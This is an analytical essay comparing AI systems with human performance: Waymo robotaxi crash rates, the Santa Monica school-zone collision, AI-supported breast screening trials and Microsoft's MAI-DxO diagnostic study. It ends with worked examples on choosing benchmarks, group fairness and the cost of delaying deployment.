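Waymo's own researchers published the most detailed peer-reviewed comparison for driving. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covers 56.7 million miles that Waymo's cars drove without a human driver up to January 2025. The researchers took crash data from Waymo's reports to NHTSA and mileage from the company's website. The human crash rates came from police records and state estimates of miles driven, limited to the same types of vehicle and road in the same places.

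Compared with human drivers, Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes with any injury, with a serious injury and with an air bag deployment. Among the 11 types of crash studied, the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where injury crashes were 96% less frequent (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%). No type was significantly more frequent for Waymo's cars.

Waymo has since extended the comparison to 271.3 million miles, through June 2026. The totals in the first two rows of the table are calculated from the percentages and differences the company reports.

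| Crashes over 271.3 million miles | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | −95% |
| Any injury | about 1,024 | about 183 | −82% |
| Injury, vehicles colliding at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Injury, one vehicle hitting another from behind | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Injury, pedestrian involved | 93 | 7 | −93% |

A count of three could easily have been higher or lower by chance, so if the human figure is right, the data are consistent with a true reduction in serious-injury crashes of about 85% to 99%. Almost half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes are rear-end collisions. Many of these are probably human drivers running into a Waymo car. Waymo's software can do little to prevent that, though a car that brakes unexpectedly can contribute.

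### Objections to the comparison

Critics want more independent evaluations because much of the data comes from Waymo or its partners, according to Quartz's summary of Los Angeles Times reporting. Waymo replies that its crash counts come from legally required reports, and that anyone can download the data and repeat the analysis. Outsiders can't check the mileage in the same way, but Waymo would have to exaggerate it enormously to change the conclusion. If the cars had driven half the reported distance, human drivers would have had about 29 serious-injury crashes over that distance, and Waymo's three would still be 90% fewer.

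The comparison is weaker in how it classifies injuries. Waymo counts an injury as serious only if the police reported it as serious, and marks the case as unknown if it can't get the police report. If three of the unknown cases were serious injuries, Waymo's serious-injury rate would double, but it would still be about 90% lower than that of human drivers.

Insurance claims are a partial check, since people seeking compensation have no reason to protect Waymo. In a study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re covering 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers.

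*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) offers another check that doesn't require mileage data, by comparing the mix of crash types among automated and human-driven cars. If intersection crashes fall by more than crashes in general, their share of the total must also fall. In Waymo's figures, they account for 39% of the injury crashes expected from human drivers and 8% of Waymo's. In the reports from all the companies, intersection crashes also make up a smaller share of crashes for automated cars than for human-driven ones. However, this method can't show whether automated cars crash less often overall.

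The comparison also leaves out freeways, where Waymo has driven relatively little, and none of the cities gets much snow. Waymo's record is therefore weak evidence of how its cars would do on a freeway or in a blizzard. Conditions differ even on city streets, because Waymo sometimes suspends its service in storms, while human drivers stay on the road and their crashes count towards the benchmark. Crash rates are also higher late at night, but Waymo can't adjust for the hour because nobody publishes human mileage by time of day. These differences could shift the result, but they are unlikely to account for a reduction of 82%.

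Robotaxis also drive without passengers part of the time, so they carry fewer people who could get hurt. This probably explains little of the difference, because air bags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes in which any vehicle's air bag deployed were also down by 82%.

Deaths are the biggest gap in the evidence. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271 million miles. By the rule of three, even a record with no deaths over that distance would fall just short of showing that Waymo's cars are no deadlier than human drivers. Waymo agrees that it has too few miles to test deaths separately. As indirect evidence, it reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of one driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and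 82% when it replaced the other driver. But reconstructing human drivers' crashes can't reveal deaths that only the software would cause, for example by entering a flooded road.

There is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than human drivers do on the same city streets. That evidence does not cover Tesla, Avride or any other company whose mileage and crashes nobody has compared in this way.

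### What a careful driver would have done in Santa Monica

An average over millions of miles can't show whether a good driver would have avoided a particular crash. On January 23, 2026, a Waymo car hit a child within two blocks of an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, during school drop-off hours. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) describes other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. The child ran into the street from behind a double-parked SUV.

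Waymo said its car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting a child, according to KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*. The company added that, in its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph.

Most of that difference comes from reaction time. If both drivers brake at 0.8 g, the human in Waymo's model starts braking about 7 feet later than the car did, which is roughly a quarter of a second at 17 mph. Software plausibly reacts that much faster than a person.

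But the model assumes that the human was also driving at 17 mph when the child appeared. A driver who saw children, a crossing guard and a row of double-parked cars might already have slowed down. By the same rough calculation, a driver with the slower human reaction would have stopped before reaching the child at 10 mph, but at 25 mph would probably have hit the child before the brakes took effect. So the "human" outcome ranges from no contact to a severe collision, depending on how fast one thinks a person would have been driving.

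Billy Riggs, a University of San Francisco professor who studies automated vehicles, told KQED that Waymo's cars obey the speed limit and many people in school zones don't. That is a fair defense in a comparison with ordinary drivers, but NHTSA opened its investigation to ask whether the car had been cautious enough given the school, the hour and the children around it. The car may have been going too fast for that street even if it reacted better than any person could.

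### Breast screening with and without AI

The best comparison with human doctors comes from Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram. In the MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this standard double reading or to reading with AI support. In the AI group, software rated each mammogram's risk and marked suspicious areas. Mammograms with the highest ratings were then read by two radiologists, and the rest by one. This cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

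In the follow-up, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) counted *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one is due. These include the cancers that the screening missed. Telegraph India's *AI-supported mammography more effective than standard screening* gives the numbers for each group.

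| | AI support | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports a specificity of 98.5% in both groups. So with AI support, the radiologists found more cancers with less reading and hardly any more false positives.

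The rise in sensitivity overstates the benefit, though. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. If all the additional cancers would otherwise have caused symptoms within two years, interval cancers should have fallen by about 76. Some were probably growing slowly enough for standard screening to find them next time, and a few might never have caused harm. If the AI group had had 355 cancers in total, like the other group, and still had 82 interval cancers, its sensitivity would have been 76.9%.

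The difference in interval cancers could also be due to chance. The rate was 12% lower with AI support, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial met its aim of showing that AI support is not appreciably worse than two radiologists. The AI group also had fewer interval cancers that were large (38 against 48) or of the more aggressive types (43 against 59), which suggests that AI support may be better. Later screening rounds should show how many of the additional cancers mattered.

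MASAI compared radiologists who had AI with radiologists who did not, so it doesn't show how well the software would do alone. ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish trial, came closer to testing that. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that AI alone found 2% fewer cancers than two radiologists, a small enough difference for the AI to count as no worse, and that one radiologist with AI found 4% more than two radiologists.

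In Britain, researchers ran Google's system on 115,973 old mammograms and compared its results with those of the first radiologist to read each one. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports a sensitivity of 54.1% for the system and 43.7% for the radiologists. The system's specificity was slightly lower, so it would wrongly flag about nine more of every 1,000 healthy women. Both sensitivities are much lower than the Swedish ones, mainly because the researchers followed the women for 39 months and counted cancers that appeared long after the scan, some of which may not have been visible at the time. It is still fair to compare the system with the radiologists, because the same cancers were counted for both, but not to compare its 54.1% with Sweden's 73.8%.

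### Microsoft's diagnostic system

Microsoft's MAI-DxO attempts the whole diagnosis, whereas a system that reads mammograms answers one question about one kind of image. MAI-DxO questions the patient, orders tests and decides when it has enough information. It uses a single language model to play a panel of five doctors, including one who argues against the leading diagnosis and one who resists expensive tests.

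In a study published in *Science* in October 2026, Microsoft's MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for generalist physicians. On 325 more typical emergency cases, it scored 80% and the physicians scored 47%, according to International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026).

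In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, an earlier version of the study, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) gave the physician or the AI two or three sentences about a patient. Another language model, the "gatekeeper", held the full case file and revealed a finding only when asked for it. In one case, a patient in the hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. MAI-DxO asked about hand sanitizer before ordering any tests and reached the right diagnosis at a cost of $795. The language model it runs on, working alone, suspected a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and got the diagnosis wrong at a cost of $3,431.

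The 2025 version used a poor human benchmark. The 21 physicians scored 20%, but they could not use search engines or other online sources, partly because the answers were online. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025) objected in *AI vs doctors* that doctors use textbooks and consult colleagues in their work. The physicians in the *Science* study had reference materials, which may explain much of their higher score.

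The doctors still worked alone. As UA.News' *Microsoft AI diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* points out, hard cases like these normally go to specialists or teams, whom the study did not test. A family doctor who recognizes that a case is beyond them and refers the patient has done the job well, but a test that accepts only the final diagnosis counts the referral as a failure. Nori and colleagues ask whether it would be fairer to compare the AI with a whole hospital team.

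The simulation also leaves out much of what makes diagnosis difficult. The gatekeeper answers in clear clinical language, whereas real patients forget things or don't know what matters, as in Bean's experiment with chatbots. If someone orders a test the original doctors never ran, the gatekeeper invents a plausible result. This is probably a minor weakness, since physicians who reviewed 508 of its answers found problems with only eight. A more serious weakness is that nobody in the simulation has to wait for a result or suffer from an unnecessary biopsy.

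None of the journal's cases involves a healthy patient, so Nori's team could not measure false positives. A system that always suspects a rare disease would do well on such cases but might harm patients in an ordinary clinic. The emergency cases are a better guide, and on them MAI-DxO's lead shrank from 47 percentage points to about 33. The lead is still large, and most of it seems to come from the underlying language model. UA.News reports that GPT-5 alone, with a short prompt, scored 78.9% on the hard cases.

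The study is good evidence that current models can work out a diagnosis from text better than a generalist working alone, but it can't show how often either would be right with a patient in the room. Microsoft plans to study this further at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, where patients who agree will use the system alongside their normal care.

### Better than whom?

The simplest standard is that a system should do better than the average person doing the task now. Waymo uses it because it shows how the number of crashes changes when robotaxis replace ordinary driving. But the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. If such driving makes up 5% of miles and has ten times the crash rate of careful driving, and careful driving has a rate of 1, the average is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.45. A car 20% safer than average would have a rate of 1.16,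 so a careful driver who switched to it would be taking more risk.

A stricter standard is to drive more safely than a careful, sober person. Waymo uses a model of such a driver to test how its software avoids collisions, but it can't calculate a matching crash rate because nobody knows how many miles people drive while careful and sober. The distinction between careful and average drivers may not matter much when Waymo's reduction in injury crashes is 82%. In the invented example, careful drivers are only 31% safer than average, and there would have to be far more bad driving than in that example for them to match Waymo. Swiss Re's study also compared Waymo with drivers of recent car models, who have fewer claims than drivers overall, and Waymo still had 90% fewer injury claims.

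A useful standard for a medical AI system is whether it does better than the care a particular patient would get without it. Someone in a city with a teaching hospital might see a team of specialists, while someone in a remote town might see one overworked generalist. MAI-DxO could be a poor substitute for the specialists but a great improvement on the generalist.

Doing better than people on average doesn't excuse a failure that a company could cheaply prevent. Waymo's cars could injure far fewer people than human drivers do and still have a defect around school buses that needed correcting. Waymo takes a similar view. It says its crash comparison doesn't determine whether the cars are safe enough, and it relies instead on a separate review before each release that looks for unreasonable risks.

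### When one group does worse

Another standard is that AI should leave no group worse off. Suppose 1,000 people in a screening program have a disease, and 100 of them belong to a group that was rare in the AI's training data. Doctors find 80% of cases in both groups. The AI finds 92% in the larger group but only 60% in the smaller one.

| | People with the disease | Missed by doctors | Missed by the AI |
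|---|---|---|---|
| Larger group | 900 | 180 | 72 |
| Smaller group | 100 | 20 | 40 |
| Total | 1,000 | 200 | 112 |

The AI reduces missed cases by 44% overall but doubles them in the smaller group. The argument for using it anyway is that 88 fewer people go undiagnosed in total. The objection is that 20 more people in the smaller group go undiagnosed, without having agreed to it, while all the benefit goes to others.

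Often the program can tell which group a patient belongs to. It can then use the AI for the larger group and keep doctors for the smaller one, and it misses only 92 people. This leaves no group worse off and also reduces the total harm. These two goals conflict only when the groups can't be separated in advance, as with an unusual form of a tumor that nobody can identify before the diagnosis.

The groups researchers have checked so far mostly seem better off with AI. Waymo reports fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists than human drivers have. In the MASAI breast-screening trial, sensitivity for women with extremely dense breasts, whose cancers are hard to see, was 71.1% with AI support and 60% without it (Diagnostic Imaging, 2026).

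Researchers can't check how AI affects every group, because people belong to countless groups and most are small. Waymo's cars, for example, had nine head-on crashes in which an air bag deployed, where human drivers would have had 13. That is too few crashes to tell whether the cars are better or worse than human drivers. Testing many groups also produces false alarms. If the AI made no difference to any of 20 groups, and each test had a 5% chance of a false alarm, there would be a 64% chance that at least one group seemed worse off. Researchers can instead name the groups at risk beforehand, such as children near schools or patients with rare tumors, and collect enough cases from each to judge.

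### The cost of waiting

Delaying a system that is better than people also leads to deaths. In a study cited by Waymo, RAND modeled this for automated cars and found that releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones.

A small example shows why, and when the conclusion fails. On some set of roads, human drivers would have 100 serious crashes a year. A company has cars that it expects would have 90, and in five years it will have cars that have 50. Releasing the current cars now prevents 50 crashes over the five years. But suppose the company is wrong and the cars would really have 120. Releasing them for five years then causes 100 extra crashes. If p is the chance that the company is wrong, releasing now is better on average when

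50 × (1 − p) > 100 × p,

which means when p is below one in three.

Good monitoring strengthens the case for early release. If the company would notice the problem and withdraw the cars after one year, the mistake would cause 20 crashes instead of 100, and releasing now would be better unless p was above 71%. Starting with a small fleet would reduce the harm further. The case for early release is therefore much stronger for systems whose failures are easy to see, such as robotaxis that crash, than for systems whose failures may stay hidden for years, such as diagnostic tools that miss tumors.

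The example leaves out the public's reaction. A serious crash can set back a company, as when California suspended Cruise's permit in 2023. If a bad release delayed the better cars by two years, the delay would lead to another 100 crashes.

If Waymo had kept its cars off the road until they made no mistakes with school buses or floods, there might have been up to 55 more serious-injury crashes. This rough estimate assumes that people would otherwise have driven the same miles themselves, but some would have walked, taken a train or stayed at home, and robotaxis also drive empty between trips. Still, Waymo's injury rate is about 18% of the rate for human drivers, so its cars reduce injuries as long as more than about 18% of their miles replace human driving.

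England has chosen to test AI in breast screening further, and in November 2026 it began a three-year trial that will involve nearly 700,000 women, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). If the Swedish results held in England, the standard reading would in the meantime find about 140 fewer cancers per 100,000 women than reading with AI, though the delay would not harm every woman whose cancer was missed.

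There are good reasons to check an AI system locally before using it widely. Sweden has standardized equipment and experienced radiologists. Kalyan Sivasailam, who runs a radiology AI company in India, told the news agency PTI that a system would need new validation on India's mixed equipment, Telegraph India reported. England differs less from Sweden, but when researchers ran Google's system on live cases at 12 British sites, they found a distribution shift and had to recalibrate its threshold. If the health service had installed it everywhere without checking, radiologists could have spent months working with the wrong threshold. Hundreds of hospitals did adopt Epic's first sepsis model without such checks, and outside researchers found its flaws only later.
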